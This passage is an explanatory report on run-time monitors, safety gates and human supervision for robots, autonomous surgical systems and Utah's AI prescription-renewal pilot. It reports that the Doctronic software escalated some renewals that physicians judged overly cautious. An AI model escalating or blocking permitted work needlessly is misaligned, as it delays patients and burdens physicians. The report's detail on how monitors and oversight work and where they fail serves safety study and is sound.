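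The second test used 30 hazardous scenes in a household simulator. In ten, a combination of harmless elements created a danger. In another ten, critical information was missing, and in the last ten, the action itself was safe but left a hazard behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten with missing information because it takes its constraints from the words of the command. Because every scene was hazardous, a system that refused every order would also have scored perfectly. SafeGate let nothing through, so these scenes did not test its contracts or its run-time monitor.

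Only the trials on a physical robot tested those parts, and the results are qualitative. Obi and colleagues report that the templates helped prevent unsafe commands, that the system requested new templates when it needed them, and that the invariants were a useful safeguard during execution. They do not say how many trials they ran, or how many missed hazards and false alarms there were. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the gate on written commands, but there is very little for the monitor meant to protect people once the robot moves.

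### The gate judges only what it receives

SafeGate's fixed rules make its decisions consistent, but it still relies on a language model to find the hazards, and the model's list may be incomplete. If the model overlooks a hazard, the rules have nothing to match, so SafeGate authorises the order without asking a question. Run-time assurance instead rejects an action unless the fallback will still be available afterwards.

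The rules also have gaps. As written, the first rule rejects only severe hazards, so the gate can authorise an order with a moderate hazard that the robot can't prevent. SafeGate also has no input for who gave the order, so it would treat a visitor's request to adjust a ventilator much like a doctor's unless the scene description identified the speaker.

The library could also cause problems, because SafeGate prompts the user to create a template when a hazard has none. On a ward, the person who wants the order carried out could end up writing the rule that allows it. A hospital would do better to send the request to someone responsible for safety, even though the robot would then have to wait.

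### Rules from hazard analysis

Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates themselves, for robots in homes. A hospital would need its own rules, and one way to find them is hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a task and ask how each step could go wrong. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues used this method in *Building Safer Robots* (2012) to develop a separate safety system for a personal robot. The system consistently detected and handled faults they deliberately introduced into the robot's controller. But they assigned risk levels by judgement and experience, and noted that estimating probabilities gets harder as the robot's surroundings become more complex.

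Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, describe a more formal method for turning hazards into rules. One of their examples is a wheeled robot with an arm, which must keep the arm folded when it drives faster than a set speed. They call driving above that speed with the arm extended a catastrophic state. States one step away from it are warning states, in which the monitor still has time to apply the brakes or lock the arm.

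SMOF requires the rules to keep the robot out of catastrophic states and to be permissive, meaning the robot can still reach the other states. Software tries combinations of interventions and keeps those that meet both requirements. A suitable set might apply the brakes if the arm is out and the robot is approaching the speed limit, and lock the arm if it is folded and the robot is already moving fast.

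In an industrial case study, a hazard analysis found 100 deviations that could cause harm, and the team derived 13 invariants. They put the monitor on a mobile robot with an arm, but their presentation reports no rates of missed hazards or false alarms. The method can prove that a set of rules prevents the catastrophic states in the model, but not that the engineers thought of every hazard.

### Rules from clinical pathways

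Hospitals already have written plans, called clinical pathways, for many treatments. A pathway sets out when a patient should receive medicine, when staff should take measurements and what results they should expect. In *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026) propose using these pathways as rules for a run-time monitor on a ward robot.

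They identify four kinds of rule. A range rule sets limits on a measurement, a timing rule sets when something should happen, and a sequence rule sets the order of actions. The fourth kind links different devices. For example, if a pill dispenser opens, the patient's blood pressure should fall within a certain time.

Their example is a patient who takes blood pressure pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The robot visits five times a day and triggers a measurement from a wearable cuff. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, should be between 110 and 140 mmHg, and each pill should lower it within one to three hours. The monitor gives every reading a margin:

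margin = the smaller of (reading − 110) and (140 − reading)

A reading of 125 has a margin of 15, while a reading of 152 has a margin of −12. A negative margin means the patient is outside the range, and its size shows by how much. The monitor calculates its confidence separately. A very high reading from a faulty cuff would be a severe violation with low confidence, so a nurse might check the cuff before changing the treatment.

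In the example, the dispenser opens again at 21:02, two minutes after the scheduled pill. The monitor can flag this at once by counting doses. It can't yet apply the blood pressure rule, because the pill has until 00:02 to work. Some pathway rules are therefore useful only for reviewing events afterwards or for giving a warning before the next dose.

In this design, the robot can't write or change its own rules. Software translates the clinician's pathway into rules in advance and sends them to the robot. This keeps clinicians in control, but it can produce false alarms when they depart from the pathway for good reasons. If a doctor skipped a dose because a patient's blood pressure was already low, the monitor would report a missed dose unless someone had updated the pathway.

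Franchini and colleagues have designed this system but not deployed it, and they invented the day of readings that illustrates it. They also warn that the method behind the confidence scores assumes that new data resemble past data, which is often untrue when a patient suddenly deteriorates. The scores may therefore be least reliable during these emergencies, when staff most need them.

### Rules from written safety manuals

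Much safety knowledge is written only for people to read, such as instructions not to mix two chemicals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate laboratory rules into a form that a monitor can check. Each rule specifies the substances, the actions it covers, the condition to test, the severity and the response. A rule against mixing an acid with bleach would apply whenever the robot tried to pour, transfer or mix either one, and would block the action if the container held the other.

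In tests on rules from sources the system had not trained on, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8 percent, compared with 39.5 percent when the same kind of model translated the rules without the extra training. The difference measures the effect of better translation, not the effect of having a monitor. The full system reproduced the formal condition exactly in only 23.1 percent of cases, but it was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, and this was often enough to trigger the right check.

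A separate test with 70 unsafe scenarios helps explain the remaining failures. The full system caught 41. With correct rules from human annotators, it caught 54, so translation errors account for 13 of its 29 misses. It missed the other 16 even with the correct rules because the monitor had no suitable type of check, such as one for reactions that release heat. A better language model could fix the translation errors, but somebody would have to program the missing checks.

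All these tests ran in simulation, where software can supply the exact contents of every container. A real laboratory or hospital pharmacy would have to get this information from sensors, labels and records. The results show that written rules can be turned into working checks, but not how well those checks would work with incomplete or incorrect data.

### Proving that the monitor works

A good rule doesn't help if the monitor applies it incorrectly. Nuclear and chemical plants use safety instrumented functions, which take a specific protective action when a dangerous condition occurs. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added one to an inspection robot for nuclear sites. Its only rule was to stop the robot if an obstacle was within 5 centimetres.

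The researchers used model checking to prove that whenever the function registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also modelled the component that passes speed commands to the motors, and proved that after a stop request it sends only a speed of zero. In a laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, including obstacles the researchers moved while it was driving.

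The word "eventually" is a serious limitation, because the proof would still hold if the robot took a minute to stop. The proof also doesn't show that 5 centimetres is enough room to stop. The hospital cart in the earlier example could stop in that distance only at speeds below about 0.14 m/s. The proof covers only the logic of the rule, so engineers still have to test the timing and choose the distance.

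The function was also less independent than the design intended because it shared a laser scanner and a computer with the navigation software. Benjumea and colleagues recommend separate hardware for a final version. They also point out that a robot can be unsafe even when stopped, for example near a hazard. On a ward, a robot that stops in front of a resuscitation trolley could delay treatment.

### What the monitor needs from the robot

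Every rule depends on information about the scene. The robot needs a sensor that can detect lids to check that the coffee has one on, and a reliable way to identify patients to check that it has reached the right one. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes how this information can be missing or wrong in a warehouse. In the scenarios he analysed for Amazon Robotics, a passing robot hides a worker from another robot's scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a moved stack of pallets throws off a robot's position estimate by more than 20 centimetres. A change in lighting lowers recognition accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months without setting off an alarm.

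Hospital staff also move beds, draw curtains and dim lights, so the same problems could occur on a ward. Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors the sensors as well as the robot. If the sensor data become unreliable, the robot should slow to 0.5 m/s or less within two seconds. His target is to detect at least 98 percent of hazards, which would still allow 1,000 misses in 50,000 test scenarios. The system is in development, and he presents these numbers as requirements, not results from working robots.

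The monitor also has to control every channel through which commands reach the robot. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) shows why this is difficult in ROS 2, a widely used software platform for robots. A long task, such as driving across a room, uses five communication channels. If the monitor blocks only the progress reports, the robot keeps driving. The monitor has to reject the task before it starts, or send a cancellation if it is already under way.

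One monitor was tested on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. The driving software did not check the arm's position, and the arm software did not check whether the robot was driving. In one trial, the robot was carrying a box when it received an order to open its gripper. Without the monitor, it dropped the box. With the monitor, it held on and continued to its destination. A hospital could use similar rules to stop a robot from releasing medicine on the way to a patient, but only if the monitor covers every route to the gripper, including manual controls and maintenance software.

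Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that checking added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per task with one pair of programs exchanging commands. The median delay reached 16.8 milliseconds for the tasks that exchanged the most data. The test used a checker that approved everything, so checking real rules could take longer. The delay hardly matters for a delivery that lasts several minutes, but it matters more for an emergency stop, which must happen quickly.

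Negri proposes that a robot should issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within its braking distance, in at least 95 percent of cases. At 2 m/s, it would travel 20 centimetres in that time. In one of his scenarios, a fleet grows from 20 robots to 50 and the delay rises to 180 milliseconds, so the robot would travel 36 centimetres before it began to brake. He also wants the receiver to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, with up to three retries, because radio interference could otherwise block a stop command without anybody noticing. A language model can analyse an order before the robot moves, but it is usually too slow to handle the emergency stop, so a simpler monitor has to do that.

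Finally, somebody has to keep the rules up to date. A hospital may introduce a new pump, change a drug protocol or turn an office into a patient room, and an old rule could then block safe actions or allow dangerous ones. New rules can also conflict with existing ones. The hospital needs a named person to approve changes, a record of which rules were in force at any time, and a set of safe and unsafe orders to test after every update. Testing safe orders helps the hospital find out whether new rules stop the robot from doing its job.

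## Autonomous surgery under a surgeon's supervision

A surgical robot often cannot safely stop halfway through a cut, so a surgeon has to be ready to finish the operation. Researchers have built robots that carry out parts of an operation by themselves, and tests on animals suggest they can do this well. There is much less evidence about how well a surgeon can supervise them.

### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon's hands

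In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a learned system of the same name on part of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. The system controlled a da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon normally operates from a console. It only clipped shut and then cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, on pig organs outside the body.

The system has a high-level and a low-level policy, both neural networks that choose what to do next from camera images. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, says that every three seconds the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the operating area. It produces an instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right". It also sets a flag that determines which of the two goes to the low-level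 policy. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Both policies learned by imitating people. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the researchers recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig specimens. According to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), they also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person recovered.

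The system completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training. It made mistakes and corrected them. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes, and the high-level policy redirected it to one. People still had to load new clips and swap the clip applier for the cutter while the robot paused. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41 percent longer. For this comparison, the researchers altered the instruments so that they would not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue.

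Eight successes out of eight are impressive for such a long sequence, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 percent. The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing. The researchers added red dye to one specimen to imitate blood, and the system still worked, but dye doesn't keep flowing and cover the camera as blood can.

Some reports of this experiment are misleading. The headline of Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) suggests a whole operation, though the text correctly describes only part of one. Others confuse SRT-H with STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, an earlier machine that joined sections of intestine in live pigs. STAR followed a sequence of states that engineers wrote by hand, and it guided itself by near-infrared markers on the tissue. Engineers could inspect that sequence before an operation, whereas SRT-H's behaviour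 comes from training. STAR could also shift control between the surgeon and the robot depending on the software's level of certainty, according to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*.

### Instructions a surgeon can read

Many learned robots turn images directly into movements, so a supervisor finds out what the robot is trying to do only by watching it. SRT-H's instructions are in ordinary words. If the screen shows "place second clip on left tube" and the surgeon sees that the first clip is loose, the surgeon knows to step in before the second clip closes. The surgeon can also override the robot by giving it a different instruction, without steering the instruments.

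Such corrections can also become training data. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), an earlier study of robots doing long tasks outside surgery, used people's spoken corrections to retrain the high-level policy, which then began to issue similar corrections itself. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the words with arbitrary codes, which suggests that the words help the robot as well as the person watching it.

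However, an instruction such as "left tube" can seem sensible even if the robot has mistaken another structure for that tube, and the low-level policy may not do what the instruction describes. The surgeon therefore has to compare each instruction with the image, and a new one can arrive every three seconds.

### Why self-correction is not an independent check

Self-correction matters because small errors add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all of them only 42 percent of the time. If it recovered from nine in ten failures, that figure would rise to 92 percent.

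The same policy chooses SRT-H's tasks and detects its errors, using the same endoscope images for both. It matched the human labels for 97 percent of task instructions, 95 percent of correction flags and 70 percent of corrective instructions. At one flag every three seconds, 95 percent accuracy means about five wrong flags in five minutes. Most of these are probably harmless, because the policy can reverse a flag three seconds later.

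An error that persists is more dangerous. If the policy misidentifies the main bile duct, which drains the liver, as the gallbladder's own duct, it will direct the robot to clip the wrong structure. The image will then be consistent with the misidentification, so nothing will trigger the flag. The policy's recovery training covered errors that look wrong on camera, such as missed grasps and misaligned grippers, but a clip placed neatly on the wrong duct may look normal. An independent check would need another source of information, such as near-infrared imaging that makes the bile ducts glow, or a surgeon who identifies the duct before the robot cuts.

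Engineers could also use separate data to build a monitor. *ImitateCholec* is a public dataset of over 18,000 demonstrations of the same clipping and cutting, including recoveries, and engineers can use it to train software to recognise surgical errors. A monitor trained on it could still miss errors that the recordings don't show.

*SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges at the end of an operation and catches failures in a more orderly way. Its software checks the result at the end of each step. If a grasp has failed, the robot returns to a position from which it can try again, so the error doesn't carry over into the next step. The robot still failed to grasp things, and most of the improvement came from how it recovered. The system also follows a written protocol, but the evidence that the protocol helped it finish the procedure is weak (*p* ≈ 0.07).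 The end of each step would give a human supervisor a natural moment to check the work, which SRT-H's continuous stream of instructions does not.

### An operation on live rabbits

Living tissue moves and bleeds, and an error can injure the animal. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings, then used it to control two robot arms in four other anaesthetised rabbits, all on one day.

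The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control to the policy and pressed a key to indicate which phase the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time. The policy completed three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, software that keeps the arms within their joint limits stopped the left arm during the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

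The policy cut with electrosurgery, which burns through tissue with an electric current. Before the current could flow, the policy's request had to pass five gates:

- its signal was above a set threshold
- it made the request twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- the system was armed
- the operator's safety interlock allowed it

The gate on the jaws tests the instrument's physical state, much like the turntable sensor later added to the Therac-25. The jaws were closed in all 108 samples recorded while the policy was burning tissue. But closed jaws don't show that the instrument is holding the right tissue, so the surgeon still has to check that.

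A separate monitor tracked the point where each instrument entered the body, because a shaft that pushes sideways there can tear the body wall. It would abort if the shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres. The deviation never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the policy's control, and passed 5 millimetres only when a person was operating the arms remotely. People did different work with the arms, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the monitor should stay on during manual control.

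In this experiment, the surgeon made some of the decisions that SRT-H's high-level policy made automatically. Yee and colleagues had trained software to recognise the phase from video, but with the endoscope they used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice in only 24.6 percent of control steps. In simulation, using such software's estimate instead of the correct phase cut the share of full approaches to the tissue from 81 to 25 percent. A high-level policy that works well with one camera may therefore fail with another, and the low-level policy can then fail too.

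They also found that accuracy on recordings did not reliably indicate safety. As they allowed more of the vision network to adapt during training, the policy's average error against the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent. A hospital that chose a surgical robot by how closely it copied recorded operations could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

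### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers describe how much a surgical robot does by itself on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares to the levels for self-driving cars. The levels usually have these meanings:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon operates while the robot guides or restricts the movement |
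| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs a task that the surgeon chooses and starts |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan and carries it out after the surgeon approves |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot plans and operates while the surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no surgeon |

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The da Vinci is normally used at this level, and surgeons used it in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025. A few systems are more autonomous. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Frontiers in Science, 2026) describes orthopaedic robots that keep the surgeon's tool within virtual boundaries, which is level 1. It also describes AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue within limits the surgeon sets and is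 closer to level 2.

SRT-H is hard to place on the scale because it performed one step of an operation that people had chosen, as at level 2, but also decided when to move from one task to the next. The scale describes who makes which decisions. It doesn't measure how safe the robot is or how much time the surgeon has to respond, so a fast level 2 robot may be harder to supervise than a slow level 3 one.

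### What a surgeon can check at robot speed

Surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome even when a robot does part of the work. But Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery* that developers have given little thought to how a surgeon can oversee these systems. The review divides the problem into sensing, planning and physical action, and a surgeon's chances of catching an error are very different in each.

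Sensing includes registration, which aligns the patient's scans with the body on the table. If the alignment is off by 5 millimetres, every later step will be off too, however accurately the robot moves. The screen can show the tool's position on the scan, and the surgeon can test the alignment by touching a landmark on the bone with a tracked pointer. If the screen shows the pointer somewhere else, the surgeon can repeat the registration before the robot starts. This is a strong check because the landmark's position doesn't depend on the software, but the result can become outdated if the patient moves.

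A plan is fairly easy to check if the robot waits for approval. The surgeon can compare the proposed path of a screw, or the next task in a gallbladder operation, with their own judgement. Checking is harder if the software changes its plan during the operation, because the robot may no longer be following the version the surgeon approved. The display should therefore make every change obvious and require new approval for important ones.

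The surgeon is least likely to catch an error in time once the robot is moving. The arms in the rabbit operations could move at up to 50 millimetres per second. If a surgeon takes half a second to notice an error and react, an instrument at that speed travels 25 millimetres, which is enough to go through a blood vessel. The surgeon can watch the movement and stop it, but only software can reliably catch a sudden error.

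Taking back control has its own risks. The surgeon has to know what the robot was doing, have both hands at the controls and start from wherever the instruments are, perhaps after months with little practice. The rabbit experiment's one failure occurred while the surgeon was handing control to the policy. Even in two of the three successful operations, only four of six measurements at the handover were within the range of the demonstrations. Engineers should therefore test handovers in both directions, including from awkward positions.

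It seems sensible to supervise steps differently depending on whether they can be undone. The robot could grasp and reposition tissue under live supervision, because it can let go and try again. Before each cut, it could pause for approval, with the tube it is about to cut marked on the image. SRT-H already paused for people to change its tools, so a few more pauses would add little time. Run-time monitors would have to cover the movements between pauses.

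### A monitor between the software and the motors

Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer at the University of Virginia, works on such monitors for robots that surgeons operate remotely. The control software in the kind of robot she studies completes a cycle every millisecond. In *Activity-Aware Error Recovery in Tele-Operated Surgical Robots*, she describes a "safety engine" that checks each command just before it reaches the motors.

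The engine uses a model of the robot's mechanics to predict the robot's next state from its current state and the command. It then compares the predicted changes in motor position, motor speed and joint position with set thresholds. If the command looks unsafe, the engine can block it or start a recovery. Like the Therac-20's protective circuits, the engine can catch a dangerous command whatever the cause, including malware or a surgeon's slip. It could also check a learned policy's commands.

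Fixed thresholds are limited because a quick pull might be normal when a surgeon is tightening a stitch but dangerous while the needle is still in the tissue. Alemzadeh's monitors therefore also track the current gesture, such as positioning the needle, pushing it through or pulling the suture. Her group found that monitors combining expert knowledge with learning from data did better than monitors using either alone. But the gesture recogniser is another learned component that can be wrong, as the phase software was in the rabbits.

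Alemzadeh also studies what the robot should do when the network between the surgeon and the patient fails. Her test conditions include the loss of half of the data packets and a delay of 500 milliseconds, which would leave the surgeon reacting to an old image. She is developing automatic recovery that depends on the current activity, since holding still may be fine between stitches but not during one.

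A monitor like this is good at catching movements that are too fast or that the command should not have produced. It can't detect a well-controlled cut through the wrong duct, because the movement itself is normal. Without published rates of missed hazards and false alarms for the complete system, a hospital couldn't judge how often the monitor would interrupt a normal operation.

### Three layers of protection on a humanoid assistant

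Some robots in the operating room would help the surgeon without touching the patient. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) programmed a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to fetch supplies and hand over instruments in a simulated operation.

A language model plans the robot's tasks, but it has to keep its predictions separate from its observations. For example, if it predicts that the surgeon will need gauze after disinfecting the skin, the robot can fetch the gauze early. If the handover depends on the disinfection, however, the robot has to wait until the cameras show or the surgeon confirms that the disinfection is finished. A wrong prediction then wastes a trip but doesn't put an object in the surgeon's way.

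Three safety layers check the robot's movements, each with more authority than the one before:

| Layer | What it monitors | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Distance to a protected area around the surgeon | Slow the robot, and stop it at the edge |
| Handover | Camera images of the robot and the surgeon | Interrupt the handover and move the robot away |
| Run-time supervisor | Unusual force, joint speed or shaking | Stop all movement |

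The supervisor's stop stays in force even after the problem has passed:

stopped now = problem now, or (stopped before and no outside recovery signal)

As with SafeGate, the planner can't undo the stop, so someone outside the system has to release the robot. Stopping is a fairly safe fallback here because a person can pick up the instruments and continue the operation.

The robot handed over the right object in 14 of 15 simple trials, compared with 12 of 15 for a system with a fixed script. In longer tasks with several objects, the robot succeeded in 6 of 7 trials and the scripted system in 4 of 7. When the surgeon changed the order of requests partway through, the robot succeeded in 13 of 16 trials and the scripted system in none. A failure rate of about one in five after such a change would be too high for a real operating room, where surgeons often change their minds.

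The test of the top layer was small. The researchers created hazards outside the cameras' view, and the robot responded protectively in 2 of 5 trials without the supervisor and in all 5 with it. If the supervisor made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

The response times are more informative. The force sensors triggered a response in about 20 milliseconds, while the camera layer took 4.8 seconds. Jia and colleagues caution that the two times are not directly comparable because they start from different triggers. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers almost 5 metres in 4.8 seconds, so the camera layer is too slow to prevent most collisions. The force sensors are fast enough, but they may respond only once the robot has touched something, in which case they can limit an injury but not prevent the contact. A simple distance sensor on the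 robot's arm could allow it to respond quickly before contact.

### The case for autonomy and who is responsible

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* argues that robots with AI could make surgery more precise and consistent, reduce fatigue and protect staff from radiation. These benefits are plausible for narrow tasks, and surgeons could choose which steps to delegate. The article also cites an estimated 143 million operations a year that people need but don't get. This shortage is a weaker argument for supervised autonomy, because a robot that needs a surgeon watching throughout doesn't free that surgeon to treat anyone else. The article also warns that the places with the greatest need often can't afford these machines.

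A surgeon supervising several robots at once would have to leave each one unwatched part of the time. That might be acceptable while a robot waits for approval between steps, but it would be much riskier during a cut, when two patients could need the surgeon at the same time.

The article recommends keeping a surgeon in charge. The AI would offer several options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of a good outcome, and the surgeon would select or change one before it is carried out. According to the article, this should make liability clearer, because otherwise an error could be the fault of the surgeon, the software or the manufacturer. That works for a decision the surgeon had time to consider, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the surgeon approves the right cut and the robot then moves 2 centimetres too far in half a second. Holding the surgeon responsible for an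 error that no surgeon could have stopped would protect nobody, and it could discourage the manufacturer from building a better monitor. A record of the approved plan, the commands and the monitor's decisions would at least help investigators establish what went wrong.

The article also notes that teams of people and AI perform worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. A surgeon's presence therefore does not prove that the system is safe, and trials would have to test the surgeon and robot together.

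Supervision is harder still when a robot keeps learning after approval. The article describes future robots that keep adjusting their grip and paths to suit each surgeon, but it notes that most AI software the FDA has approved is locked and needs a new review if it changes. There is also a practical reason for caution, because a surgeon who has watched a robot perform fifty operations has learned where it tends to fail, and an overnight update can make that knowledge wrong. The article proposes update protocols, spot checks and audit trails. A hospital could also let the software learn only between operations, test each new version on past failures, and tell the surgeon what has changed before the next patient arrives.

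## AI prescription renewal in Utah

A doctor can usually check an AI's prescription renewal before the patient takes the medication, whereas a surgeon may have half a second to stop a robot's mistake. Utah has started a pilot in which doctors check renewals this way, and it plans to relax the checks in stages.

In the pilot, software from Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal lets a patient keep getting a drug after the original prescription runs out. The software began taking requests in December 2025, and patients pay $4 for each renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

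Utah and Doctronic set the terms in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which they signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The software may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The state has since removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches) from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

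### How a request moves through the system

The patient creates an account and acknowledges that they are dealing with an AI system. An outside service confirms their identity. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't do this, the request ends. Otherwise, the software searches Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it passes the case to a physician.

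Next, the software asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It should escalate if the case is complicated, the information conflicts or there are signs of a problem with the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

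Approved renewals go to the patient's pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician.

The drug list works as a pre-execution gate, because the software can't renew a drug that isn't on it. Escalation is the fallback, but the software controls when it happens. If a patient doesn't mention a new pregnancy and no question prompts them to, nothing will trigger escalation. Doctronic also planned to have a language model review every conversation, but the pregnancy wouldn't appear in the conversation. The pharmacist is a more independent check, since they may know the patient and have their own record of past prescriptions.

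The software also gets little feedback. An insulin controller receives a new glucose reading every five minutes, while a patient with a 90-day renewal may not contact Doctronic again for three months.

### Three phases of review

The agreement replaces prior approval with retrospective review, and then reduces the share of cases that physicians review:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
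| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and approval from the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before it can move to phase 2. This is an important improvement because the earlier requirement, 250 patients across 192 drugs, averaged little more than one patient per drug. Most of those patients would probably have taken a few common drugs, so the software could have reached phase 2 with hardly any tests on blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes on the original drug list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

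The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore has to decide what is good enough after it has seen the results. It was stricter with another company, Legion Health, requiring more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000.

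### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. In the remaining cases, the physician asked for more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, either the first or the second physician accepted 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

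For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | about 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | about 4 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | about 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | about 19 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | about 9 |

The 97 percent figure favors the software because only disputed cases went to a second physician, whose opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If both physicians had to accept a renewal, the rate would be at most 91 percent. Neither figure would meet the standard the state set for Legion Health, although the two pilots may define agreement differently.

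State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, claims that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Establishing this would require two physicians to judge the same cases separately, including those the first physician accepted.

These figures also don't measure safety directly. A physician may ask for a blood test without having found an error, or may miss an error and agree. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information its software had gathered, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. Automation bias may also have made them too ready to accept its recommendations.

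Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

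The state has started an independent review of the data, but its FAQ included no result in late October 2026. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 in August. The pilot's initial 12 months ended in October, and according to the FAQ, the Office had not yet decided whether to continue it.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could respond to the overly cautious escalations by tuning the software to approve more renewals. This would save patients time by reducing false alarms, but it could also let more unsafe renewals through. The state appears to recognise this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet, which says "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

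Tuning also weakens the evidence from earlier cases, because physicians reviewed a different version of the software. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, similarly warned that companies can substantially change a product after a customer has accepted it. A reasonable safeguard would be to require prior approval again for a set number of cases after each significant change.

### What 250 clean cases would show

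Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the software makes a serious error at a rate *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

The chance of completing 250 renewals without a serious error falls to 5 percent when the true error rate, *p*, is about 1.2 percent, so the rate could still be that high at the 95 percent bound. Software that made a serious error in one renewal out of 100 would have about an 8 percent chance of completing all 250 without one. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives approximately the same bound.

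If the next 1,000 cases also had no serious errors, the bound would fall to about 0.24 percent, or one error in roughly 420 renewals. That would be much better evidence, but a service handling 100,000 renewals a year could still make up to 240 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble the first ones.

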